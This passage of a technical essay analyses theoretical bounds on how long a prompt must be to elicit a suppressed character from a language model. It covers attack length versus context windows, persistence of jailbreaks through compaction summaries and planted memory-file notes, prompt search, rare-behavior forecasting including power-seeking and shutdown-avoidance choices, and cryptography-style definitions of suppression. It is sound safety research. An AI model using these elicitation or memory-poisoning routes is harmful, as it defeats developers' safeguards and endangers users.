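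Poor use of long inputs might also weaken the defense. A developer's instructions usually come at the beginning of the text, and a model that loses track of early material could lose track of them too. Retrieval scores don't show which effect is larger.

### Text that pushes back

The attacker never has the whole window, because the reply takes up space, and so does any aligning prompt that the developer puts first. In Theorem 2, the length at which an attack is guaranteed to work grows in proportion to the length of the aligning prompt, by a factor of β′/β.

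This result requires stricter conditions than Theorem 1. Wolf and colleagues require P− and P+ to differ after any text that ends in a bad sentence, and every bad sentence to be less likely under P+ than under P−. An attacker can therefore begin with one bad sentence, whatever the developer wrote before it, and then exploit the difference between P− and P+ that follows. This seems to be why the formula has an extra sentence at the end. The square-root term allows for chance, since a particular aligning prompt may carry more evidence for P+ than the average one.

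In principle, a developer could use the factor β′/β to leave too little room for the attack. With the measured values of 30 and 20 nats, an aligning prompt of m sentences calls for an attack of about 1.5m sentences, so the guaranteed attack no longer fits once the aligning prompt takes up more than 40% of the window. Wolf and colleagues also give a range of 2 to 3 for the ratio, which would lower the limit to between a quarter and a third of the window. For a million-token model, these limits mean 250,000 to 400,000 tokens of exemplary text before every conversation. The developer would pay to process this text, and honest users would have less space. A shorter attack might still work, because the guarantee gives only an upper bound on the length needed.

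The theorem also assumes that the aligning prompt is a sample of what P+ would write, but developers usually write instructions. A rule against insulting users may provide more or less evidence than a page of polite prose, and the formula doesn't determine which.

In a conversation, the model's own replies also take up space in the context window. Wolf and colleagues give the example of a user who opens by asking for a racist statement. An aligned model refuses, and under Theorem 3 the user then has to outweigh that refusal and every later reply like it.

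Suppose there are ten exchanges, each of the model's replies is five sentences long, the character has a weight of 10⁻⁹, ε and δ are both 0.1, and the other values are those measured for agreeableness. The guaranteed attack then takes about 165 sentences, or 16 to 17 per message:

| Purpose | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Outweighing the model's replies | 75 |
| Allowance for luck | 78 |
| One opening sentence per message | 10 |
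| Overcoming the starting deficit and reaching ε | 1.2 |

Almost none of the text is needed to offset the character's small weight. With the model's replies, the conversation is about 4,300 tokens long, twice what GPT-3 could hold and less than half a percent of a million-token window. A user who asks for one-sentence answers can reduce the 165 sentences to about 61.

The allowance for luck applies to each exchange separately and grows with the number of exchanges, so after about 650 exchanges of this kind the guaranteed attack would no longer fit in a million tokens. This limit probably arises because the bound is loose. The bound assumes that the model keeps writing like P+ to the end, but once P− has more than half of the current weight, most replies come from P− and add evidence in the attacker's favor. The model then tends to keep writing like P−, so the attacker can stop pushing.

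An attacker who can put everything into the first message avoids the problem. For the same character and evidence per sentence, Theorem 1 guarantees success with two sentences.

### When the text outgrows the window

A long enough conversation fills any finite context window. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can handle this by dropping the oldest text first. Evidence in the dropped text then no longer affects the model's next token. If the oldest text is the developer's aligning prompt and the software doesn't keep it in place, the interface drops that defense first. If the software does keep it in place, the interface drops the attacker's early sentences instead.

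A model with a finite context window no longer fits the mixture for the conversation as a whole. In the mixture, an author picked by a coin toss at the start remains the author throughout, even if only the first line gave a clue to who it was. Once that line has left the window, the model goes back to the odds that the remaining text supports.

Agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools, usually summarize old text instead of dropping it, a method developers call compaction. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, when the window is nearly full, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code has the model summarize the history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and leaving out redundant tool output. The agent then continues from the summary and the five files it used most recently. Agents can also keep notes in files that outlast a session. Anthropic reports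 that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens on long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the newer model can work on an engineering problem for days.

Compaction cannot make a behavior possible if no prompt that fits in the window could elicit it. After compaction, the model's next token depends only on the text now in the window, including the summary. If the summary leads to bad behavior, then the summary and whatever follows it form a prompt that fits in the window and elicits that behavior. Compaction does change who writes the prompt. A model may treat "we have agreed to skip the safety checks for this project" with suspicion when a user types it, but could treat it as an established fact when it appears in a summary the model wrote.

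The mixture formula roughly predicts when a character survives compaction. Suppose an attacker has made P− dominant, so that the model's summary comes from P−. If the summary has m sentences and each carries β nats of evidence for P−, the total is mβ nats. The new window starts from the original weight α with only the summary as evidence, so P− stays dominant if mβ is a few nats more than ln(1/α). If α is one in a billion and β = 5, five sentences are enough, and the character can pass from window to window indefinitely without further help from the attacker.

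For a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the deficit is about 2,300 nats, which a million-token window can overcome many times over. Compaction undoes this because the summary acts as a second, much narrower window. A summary of 100 sentences carries only 500 nats, which leaves the character's weight negligible, near 10⁻⁷⁸³.

This estimate probably favors the attacker, because it assumes that P− and P+ write noticeably different summaries. Theorem 1 requires a difference only on average over the texts that P− writes, so its premise can hold even if the summaries are alike. A list of unresolved bugs may read the same whoever compiles it, in which case the summary carries little evidence and the character disappears. The five recent files, however, help the attacker, because they are kept unsummarized and may contain text that an attacker planted.

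An influence lasts longer in a memory file than in a summary. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, Claude Code loads a file of standing notes when it starts work. An aligning prompt occupies the same position. A sentence in P−'s style that gets into such a file counts as evidence in every later session until someone removes it. With α at 10⁻⁹ and β at 5, two such sentences cut the deficit from 20.7 nats to 10.7. This shortens the guaranteed attack in each of those sessions from 4.9 sentences to 2.9, even for attackers who didn't plant the sentences.

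Agents also make it harder to say what the theorem applies to. For longer outputs, Wolf and colleagues suggest scoring whole paragraphs instead of single sentences, but this works only while the scored text fits in the window. An agent might spend a week on a harmful project whose steps each look innocent, so that the harm appears only in the full record. The model alone does not assign a probability to that record. The probability also depends on the software that decides what to summarize, the files the agent keeps, and what its tools return, so there is no single distribution P to split into P− and P+.

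## Finding the prompt, and meeting the behavior by chance

A behavior is reachable if some prompt for it fits in the context window and someone can find that prompt with a feasible amount of effort. Theorem 1 shows only that a prompt exists, and finding it may be easy or infeasible. A behavior can also appear without a search if enough people use the model for long enough.

### A character nobody can sample from

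The proof of Theorem 1 takes its prompt from texts that P− would generate, but Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications this component "is not accessible to us". They respond that any text with a high enough likelihood ratio works, whatever its source. Prompts from the fine-tuned stand-ins changed the behavior of Llama 2 13B chat within a few sentences, so Wolf and colleagues describe the prompts of their theory as "computationally tractable".

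A formula underlies their result that long prompts sampled from P− usually succeed. If the variance of the evidence grows by less than σ² per sentence, a prompt drawn from P− fails with probability at most δ once it is longer than both of these numbers of sentences:

- (2/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)
- 4σ² / (β²δ)

For a weight of 10⁻⁹, ε = 0.1 and the values estimated for agreeableness (β = 20, σ² = 50), the first number is 2.4. The second is 5 if one failure in ten is acceptable and 50 if only one in a hundred is.

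Finding a prompt is thus easy for anyone who can sample from P−. Someone who has only the model can generate texts without a prompt until one comes from P−. Each text does so with probability α, so this takes about 1/α texts on average. That is a billion texts when α is 10⁻⁹ and 10¹⁰⁰ texts when α is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, although the prompt needed in the second case is only about ten times as long.

People do far better than this because they can usually guess how an unwanted character writes. For example, anyone who has read a hostile forum can imitate its posts. Fine-tuning a model to stand in for the unwanted component automates the guess. Wolf and colleagues argue that the stand-in should resemble the true component if the original model's training data resembled the fine-tuning data.

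The guess can also be wrong. For example, the chat model resisted the text from the stand-in that used line breaks. The character who opens every text with a 1,900-token password would be even harder to imitate, because a copy fine-tuned on rude statements would never write the password. The experiments therefore show that prompts could elicit two traits from a 2023 model. People can describe and illustrate both traits, so the experiments are not evidence about characters nobody has thought of.

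Even a short trigger can exist and be infeasible to compute. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse.

### What short prompts can reach

Searches for a prompt that produces a given single token often succeed. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system into a desired state. The starting state is a piece of text, and a prompt of at most k tokens is placed in front of it. An output belongs to the "reachable set" if some such prompt makes the model produce it under greedy decoding. The paper excludes the trivial case in which the user types the output. A model is "k-ε controllable" on a dataset if at most a share ε of the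 pairs of starting text and desired output have no working prompt of k tokens or fewer.

This definition requires only that a prompt exist, but Bhargava and colleagues found the prompts in their experiments, so their successes are also reachable in the stricter sense. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens, far too many to try, so they used automatic search methods guided by the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output.

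*What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting* tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on passages from Wikipedia. In at least 97% of cases, a prompt of up to ten tokens could make the model continue with the passage's real next token. For the 75 tokens that were already most likely, such a prompt existed in at least 85% of cases. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. The percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists.

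Bhargava and colleagues conclude that an unlikely output may still be reachable with a different prompt. A low probability of the first kind, that of a token after one prompt, is therefore not proof of safety. Their experiments cover only single tokens in older models, though, and eliciting one token does not imply that a whole reply can be elicited.

Short prompts cannot reach every long reply. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces exactly one reply. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are about Vᵏ prompts of up to k tokens, so they can produce at most about Vᵏ of the V²ᵏ possible replies that are 2k tokens long. If k = 10 and V = 32,000, these prompts can produce at most one in 10⁴⁵ of the possible 20-token replies from a given starting text. The same limit applies to ordinary sampling if "reaching" a reply means giving it a probability above one half, because no prompt can do that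 for two replies at once.

In a model with a finite context window, most strings longer than half the window cannot be elicited, although softmax gives each of them a positive probability. This doesn't rule out any behavior, because a behavior such as rudeness includes a great many strings.

### Any vector, but not any text

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) seems to prove the opposite. It proves that GPT-style transformers are surjective for almost every setting of their parameters, meaning that every point in the output space comes from some input. The exceptions, such as a network whose weights are all zero, form a set of measure zero, so a training process with some randomness is very unlikely to end at one. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, at least in theory, safety training cannot prevent such a model from producing harmful output.

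The result depends on how a transformer layer updates a vector. The layer normalizes the vector to a standard scale, computes an adjustment from the normalized vector, and adds the adjustment to the original. Because the normalized vector is bounded, the adjustment is too.

Suppose the input is a single number x, and the layer adds an adjustment that varies continuously with x and is never larger than 3 in either direction. The output is at most 10 when x = 7 and at least 10 when x = 13, so it must be exactly 10 somewhere in between. The same argument works for any target. For vectors, the result follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a ball into itself has at least one fixed point, meaning a point that it maps to itself. If the map sends x to the target minus the adjustment at x, a fixed point is an input that produces the target. A network made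 by stacking surjective layers is also surjective.

The normalization and the addition are essential. Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that softmax attention alone is not almost always surjective, and neither is a plain two-layer network with either of two common activation functions.

In these proofs the input can be any vector, but text supplies only the vectors for the model's tokens. Du and colleagues use a compactness argument to show that, when inputs are limited to these vectors, the final vector stays in a bounded region however long the prompt is. A transformer that reads text is therefore not surjective. This is consistent with the proofs, because outputs outside that region come only from input vectors that correspond to no text.

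Text can reach only scattered points inside the region. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 256,000 takes about 18 bits. A vector of 4,096 entries, stored at 16 bits each, takes 65,536 bits, so one freely chosen vector can take about as many values as a sequence of roughly 3,600 tokens. Someone who has a model's weights can feed it such vectors, but a person typing into a chat window cannot. Image inputs fall in between, because pixel values vary in much finer steps than words do.

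Grivas and colleagues caution that the internal vector needed to rank a token first may be hard for the rest of the network to compute. Surjectivity partly answers this concern, because some input vectors do produce that internal vector, though perhaps no text does. Jiang and Haghtalab note that their surjectivity theorem does not guarantee that harmful inputs "can be found with efficient computation or a feasible amount of information". Like the probability floor, their result applies equally to all outputs, so it cannot be used to distinguish a well-suppressed behavior from a common one.

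### Waiting for the behavior

If each query has the same chance p of producing a behavior, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When n × p is small, this is approximately n × p. The table assumes a service that answers a billion queries a day.

| Chance per query | At least once in a day | At least once in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 63% | nearly certain, with about 365 occurrences expected |
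| 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 31% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

A behavior with a one-in-a-billion chance therefore appears within days, while one with a chance of 10⁻²⁰ would probably not appear even if the service ran for a million years.

If ordinary queries provide no evidence for or against an always-bad character with a weight of one in a billion, its bad behavior appears as often as random accidents of that frequency. But a chosen prompt of about five sentences (at β = 5) brings out the character, while no prompt affects the accidents. If the character's weight is 10⁻²⁰ instead, the wait for a chance appearance is 10¹¹ times longer, but the prompt needed is only about twice as long.

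Real queries also differ in how likely they are to elicit the behavior. Suppose two models each misbehave on one query in two million on average. In the first, every query has a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of eliciting the misbehavior. In the second, one query in a million has a chance of one half and the rest have zero chance. After a million random queries, both models have a 39% chance of having misbehaved at least once. But a user who finds a sensitive query in the second model can repeat it and succeed half the time, while the first model has no such query. A developer therefore needs to know the largest elicitation probabilities as well as the average.

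### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mainly from Anthropic, developed a method for predicting the largest elicitation probabilities. They wanted to use a test of hundreds or thousands of queries to estimate what would happen over a much larger number. They forecast three quantities:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries
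- the behavior frequency, which is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one reply shows the behavior when the model answers each query once

Aggregate risk generalizes the formula above to queries that differ in their chance of producing the behavior. It equals 1 minus the product of every query's chance of not producing the behavior.

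Their main technique, the Gumbel-tail method, first converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory shows that the largest values in samples from many different sources follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern. The score that only one query in n exceeds should then lie on a straight line when plotted against ln n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

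Suppose a test finds that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁵. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, and the method predicts that each further tenfold increase in queries will shrink it by the same ratio.

| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ (measured) |
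| 10,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fine-tuned only for helpfulness, write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments they measured the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer. They could compute this from the token probabilities without sampling, which let them measure the probability of answers too rare to show up in samples. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

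For forecasts of the risk at 90,000 samples made from only 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes tested, the Gumbel-tail method's worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler log-normal baseline, which assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, was off by a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk.

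The measured answer was only one of many harmful ones, so Jones and colleagues also sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword specific to each substance. In this smaller test, with 10,000 queries and mostly 100 replies to each, their forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 on the same logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.5. In another experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

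They also found that aggregate risk can be high even when no query has a high elicitation probability. A user who keeps sending varied queries may eventually get a harmful answer even if no single query produces it reliably.

Varied queries can also raise elicitation probabilities, because sending many random queries amounts to searching for prompts at random. A character with a weight of one in a billion starts 20.7 nats behind. Suppose the evidence a random query provides for it is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 nats (an invented figure). The best of 100,000 queries then provides about 12.8 nats, which leaves the character 7.9 nats behind and raises its current weight to about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Jones and colleagues compare drawing more queries to running an optimizer for more steps.

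An attacker who learns from each reply does not draw queries at random, and Jones and colleagues did not study such attackers. They assume that queries at deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Their forecasts covered only deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, so that they could compare the forecasts with true values. They did not test whether the line stays straight when extended to billions of queries.

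### Probabilities over inputs

Elicitation probability is the chance that a randomly sampled reply to a fixed query shows a given behavior. If a model always gives the same reply to the same input, the behavior's probability can instead be measured as the share of possible inputs that trigger it. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, introduced this problem for language models under the name "low probability estimation". They choose a distribution of inputs and a target token, then estimate how often the model's top-ranked next token is the target.

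They used small transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random tokens weighted by their frequency in Python code or in Spanish text. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and gave each estimation method a budget of 65,536 runs, so that plain random sampling would almost always return zero.

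Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target more common, then weights each hit to correct for the change. Suppose the target appears once in a billion ordinary inputs. The new distribution might produce it once in 100 inputs, with each triggering input 10 million times more common than before. Each hit then gets a weight of 10⁻⁷. Ten hits in 1,000 tries add up to 10⁻⁶, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct probability, 10⁻⁹.

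Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often the tail of that distribution would produce the target, without looking for triggering inputs. In the better of the two versions, Wu and Hilton split each internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and treat the parts as independent. Recombining the parts of 65,536 vectors in every possible way gives about 4.3 billion artificial examples.

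In these experiments, importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find triggering inputs, so it is at least as hard as searching for a prompt. In the SHA-256 example, nobody can find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of the probability that an input has it, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

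*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same models and targets and shows that the ranking of methods depends on how they are scored. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. Fitting that adjustment requires the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

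Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p it is

the integral from q to p of (t − q) / (t + c)ᵃ dt

The small constant c prevents division by zero. The exponent a sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. Ignoring c, the two penalties are equal at a = 1.5, and a = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The loss is "proper", meaning that an estimator does best on average by reporting its actual estimate. When averaging over targets, Parulekar and Liu weight each loss so that an error by a given factor counts about the same at a probability of 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵.

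They also contribute an estimator that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with artificial internal vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones, and scores each by how close the target token comes to ranking first. At each stage, it discards the vectors that score below a threshold, copies the rest, changes the copies at random while keeping their scores from falling below the threshold, and then raises the threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions of vectors that pass each stage. If half passed every time, 30 stages would give an estimate of about 10⁻⁹.

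With equal penalties, this method beat all earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. With heavier penalties for underestimates, extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. Without the adjustment, importance sampling no longer did best, since it often found no triggering input and returned zero. The best method thus depends on whether missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

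The results for probabilities near 10⁻⁹ are uncertain because 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four such events. Parulekar and Liu put the relative error of these reference values at about 48%. They also caution that the extreme vectors their method finds may not correspond to any sequence of tokens, so, as with surjectivity, finding such a vector does not show that a prompt exists. They present the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified limits on a model's behavior. The methods have not been tested on models with more than four layers or on realistic prompts.

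Importance sampling can also estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a fixed query. Parulekar and Liu report that Angell and colleagues, also in 2026, did this by sampling from a version of the model steered toward unsafe answers and reweighting the results, which takes far fewer samples than random sampling.

A behavior can have a low probability over inputs and still have an enormous number of triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens. Under greedy decoding, each prompt either always triggers the behavior or never does, so if a prompt chosen uniformly at random has a 10⁻⁹ chance of triggering it, about 10³⁶ prompts trigger it every time. A behavior with a single trigger would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵, and an estimator accurate only down to 10⁻⁹ could not distinguish it from a behavior with no triggers.

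### How far the measurements reach

Estimation methods would have to measure much smaller values to show that a character's weight is low enough for prompt length alone to protect against it. The table compares the smallest values tested with the weights below which the guarantees no longer provide a prompt that fits in a million-token window. The tested values are for a different quantity, the share of inputs that trigger a token, so the comparison is only one of scale.

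| | Value | Distance below certainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest events in the input-probability tests | 10⁻⁹ | 21 |
| Weight limit from the bound without β (ε = 0.1) | 10⁻¹⁰⁹ | 250 |
| Weight limit from Theorem 1, evidence fading with η = 0.5 | 10⁻⁹⁷⁰ | 2,200 |
| Weight limit from Theorem 1, constant evidence of 5 nats | 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁵⁷⁴ | 250,000 |

Even the mildest of these limits is 100 orders of magnitude below the probability of the rarest events in the tests, which is too low to reach by sampling. At a billion queries a day, an event with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁹ would occur on average once every 10¹⁰⁰ days.

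Exact calculation can set much lower limits. A program can add up the log probabilities of a text's tokens however small the total gets, and comparing the model's total with a stand-in's puts an upper limit on the stand-in's weight. The earlier limit of about 10⁻⁸⁷ for the stand-in with line breaks was calculated this way. Lowering the limit to 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁵⁷⁴ would require a text of about a million tokens in which every sentence had a log probability 5 nats higher under the stand-in than under the model. Each limit applies only to the character that the stand-in represents, so a developer would need another for each different way the model might misbehave.

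## Whether an astronomically long prompt counts as suppression

Suppose training has pushed an unwanted character's weight down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. At 5 nats of evidence per sentence, Theorem 1 still guarantees that some prompt brings the character out, but that prompt is about 460,000 sentences (nine million tokens) long, too long for a million-token context window.

People disagree about whether a behavior is suppressed when only an astronomically long prompt can elicit it, because they apply different standards. On the removal standard, a behavior is suppressed only if no prompt of any length elicits it. On the reachability standard, it is suppressed if nobody can feasibly find a prompt that elicits it and fits in the context window. On the budget standard, "suppressed" has no meaning without stated limits on prompt length, the number of queries and the attacker's computing power.

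### Removal

Wolf and colleagues apply the removal standard when they conclude that a prompt or a conversation can reverse any realistic alignment of a frozen model. The best argument for this standard is that limits on attackers are not properties of the model. They can loosen while the weights stay the same, as context windows lengthen, search methods improve and people learn from each other's jailbreaks. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall them when an attack becomes practical.

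The reply is that no softmax model meets this standard if "removed" means the behavior has zero probability, so a developer cannot use it to choose between two models or to tell whether another month of safety training helped. Activation steering, which Wolf and colleagues suggest as a remedy, does not change this, because the steered model still ends in a softmax.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) developed a way to prove that the chance of a harmful reply to a given prompt is at least a certain size. They treat all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, steer the search toward harmful branches, and add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. The sum can never exceed the true probability, however badly the search goes. The method is useful for learning how large a risk is, but it adds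 nothing as a test of whether a behavior has been removed entirely, because every possible reply already has a probability above zero.

A defender of the removal standard can adopt a weaker reading, under which a behavior is removed when it is not promptable. Some models would then pass, including one that ignores its prompt. But a model that writes a rude sentence one time in five, whatever the user types, would also pass, so the standard would need a separate limit on how often the behavior appears unprompted. Nobody knows how to verify that a behavior is not promptable in a real assistant, because the claim covers every prompt of every length.

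### Reachability

The case for the reachability standard is that a prompt can't cause harm if nobody can send it. Similarly, people don't consider a bank account open just because some string of characters would unlock it. Wolf and colleagues partly concede this point, allowing that limits on prompt length could in theory serve as guardrails.

One reply is that context windows have been growing, from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to about a million in 2026, an average of a little over two years for each tenfold increase. A behavior that can't be prompted only because the prompt is too long for the window may therefore become promptable even if the character's weight stays the same.

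A more serious objection is that nine million tokens is an upper bound, and a shorter prompt may work. If the model had Gemma 2's probability floor, the corresponding lower bound would be about 32,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current context window. Where the shortest working prompt falls between these two figures is unknown. The word "feasibly" is also ambiguous, because the first person to find a prompt may need months, after which anyone who reads about it can use it immediately.

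Like the weaker reading of removal, the reachability standard misses behavior that appears without a prompt. The model that is rude one time in five counts as suppressed because no prompt makes rudeness likely.

### How cryptography gave up on perfection

Cryptographers faced a similar choice between a guarantee against everyone and a guarantee against attackers with limited means. The mathematician Claude Shannon treated both in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He defined a system as perfectly secret if intercepting a coded message does not change the probabilities an enemy assigns to the possible messages.

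For example, suppose an enemy thinks there is a 70% chance that a general will order an attack and a 30% chance of a retreat. The general and the recipient have secretly tossed a coin, and they swap the words "attack" and "retreat" if it landed tails. Whichever order the general gives, the enemy is equally likely to intercept either word, so even with unlimited computing power the enemy would still put the chance of an attack at 70%.

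Shannon proved that perfect secrecy is possible but requires at least as many keys as possible messages, which makes it impractical for most purposes. The nearest equivalent in a language model would be a behavior whose probability no prompt changes. A model that ignores its prompt has this property, but it would be a poor assistant.

Shannon also estimated how much coded text an enemy needs before only one solution remains. He divided the logarithm of the number of keys by the redundancy of the language, which is roughly how much each letter narrows the possibilities. For a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, the estimate is about 30 letters. Elicitation theorems likewise divide the starting deficit by the evidence per sentence.

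Shannon used "theoretical secrecy" for the study of secrecy against an enemy with unlimited time. "Practical secrecy" concerns the work needed to solve a cipher, which may differ greatly between two ciphers even if both have a unique solution after the same number of letters. Shannon (1945), a forerunner of the paper, describes the practical problem as making systems hard to solve even though a solution is theoretically possible. Like the theory of theoretical secrecy, Theorem 1 addresses how much text is enough, but not how much work it takes to find that text.

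Later cryptographers built their field on the practical problem. Diffie and Hellman (1976) argued in *New Directions in Cryptography* that the theories of communication and computation were beginning to provide the tools. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, credit Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali with the first formal definitions of security for encryption. Goldwasser and Micali also designed a scheme with a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme efficiently could also efficiently solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard.

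### Two ways to say "too small to matter"

An attacker with limited means can still get lucky, so these definitions have to allow some chance of success. They usually require that chance to be a negligible function, a term that formalizes the idea of a success probability "too small to matter" (Bellare, 1997, *A note on negligible functions*).

A function f of a security parameter λ, such as the length of a key in bits, is negligible if, for every polynomial p,

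p(λ) × f(λ) approaches 0 as λ grows

The polynomial represents the number of attempts. One blind guess at a key of λ bits succeeds with probability 2⁻λ. LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as Negligible Success Probability* considers an attacker who makes λ⁴² guesses, whose chance of success is λ⁴²/2^λ. This still goes to zero as λ grows, because 2^λ grows faster than any polynomial.

A negligible probability may become small only when the key is long. An attacker who makes n⁴² guesses at an n-bit key could try every 256-bit key many times over, because 256⁴² is 2³³⁶. For a 512-bit key, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 2⁻¹³⁴. The definition of "negligible" describes what happens in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee a small chance at any particular key length.

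Bellare and colleagues therefore recommend concrete bounds. In its simplest form, a concrete bound gives actual numbers for t and ε and states that no attacker who runs for at most time t succeeds with probability above ε. Bellare and colleagues separately count the attacker's computing time, queries and amount of text seen, because obtaining genuine samples from a target is usually harder than doing calculations offline. For each combination of resources, they define the advantage function as the greatest advantage over guessing that any attacker with those resources can gain.

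One of their results concerns a way of encrypting long messages by repeated use of a scrambling function that works on short blocks. If the blocks are 64 bits and each message fills one block, the attacker's advantage is at most about

2ε′ + q²/2⁶⁴

where q is the number of messages seen and ε′ is the best advantage against the scrambling function itself. The second term is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ after a million messages and close to 1 after four billion, when the guarantee is worthless. Bellare and colleagues also found attacks that nearly match their bounds, so users know that the risk really does grow this way. For elicitation prompts, by contrast, the known upper and lower bounds on length can differ by a factor of several hundred.

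### Suppression relative to a budget

Claims about language models can take the same form. Let S(L, q, t) be the greatest chance that any attacker has of eliciting the behavior at least once, using prompts of at most L tokens, q queries and computing time t. The behavior is suppressed at level ε for that budget if S(L, q, t) is no greater than ε. A full statement must also specify what the attacker has access to, such as the model's weights or a fine-tuned stand-in for the unwanted character.

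The budget standard keeps the advantages of the other two. It covers accidents, because an honest user who sends q ordinary queries is one of the "attackers" over whom S takes its maximum. It makes the effect of a longer window explicit, because L is one of its parameters. It also allows degrees, so a developer can claim that this year's model withstands a larger budget than last year's.

The standard defines suppression but doesn't make it any easier to demonstrate, because S is a maximum over all attackers, including ones nobody has thought of. Cryptographers have the same difficulty. According to the textbook *Cryptography*, no known practical cryptosystem can be proved to require a very large number of operations to break. They rely instead on reductions to problems, such as factoring large numbers, that many capable people have failed to solve efficiently. The assumption that these problems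 are hard is unproved, but it is public, precise and heavily tested.

No such assumption supports a claim about α. The assumption would have to be something like "no efficient method finds a text that favors this character by more than 1,000 nats", and no researcher has reduced a known hard problem to finding a jailbreak in an ordinary trained model. The Llama 2 experiments give some reason to doubt such an assumption, since a fine-tuned copy of the model found suitable texts for two traits quite easily.

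A small probability can also give less protection here than in cryptography. A key of 128 random bits is secure because a guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A character with a weight of 2⁻¹²⁸ has a deficit of 88.7 nats, and at 5 nats per sentence Theorem 1 guarantees a prompt of 19 sentences that elicits it. The small weight protects against people who wait for the character to appear, but hardly against people who can imitate it. If a training method made the weight α a negligible function of some parameter λ, such as 2⁻λ, the prompt would still grow only in proportion to λ. Prompt length would grow faster than every polynomial in λ only if the logarithm of 1/α did.

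In Shannon's theory, a secrecy system is a family of transformations, each selected by a key, and all its secrecy comes from the enemy's uncertainty about which one is in use. A system with only one key therefore has no secrecy. A frozen model is a single function, the same for every user, so it has no key to change when someone finds a prompt that works. That prompt works on every copy of the model until the developer changes the model or adds a filter.

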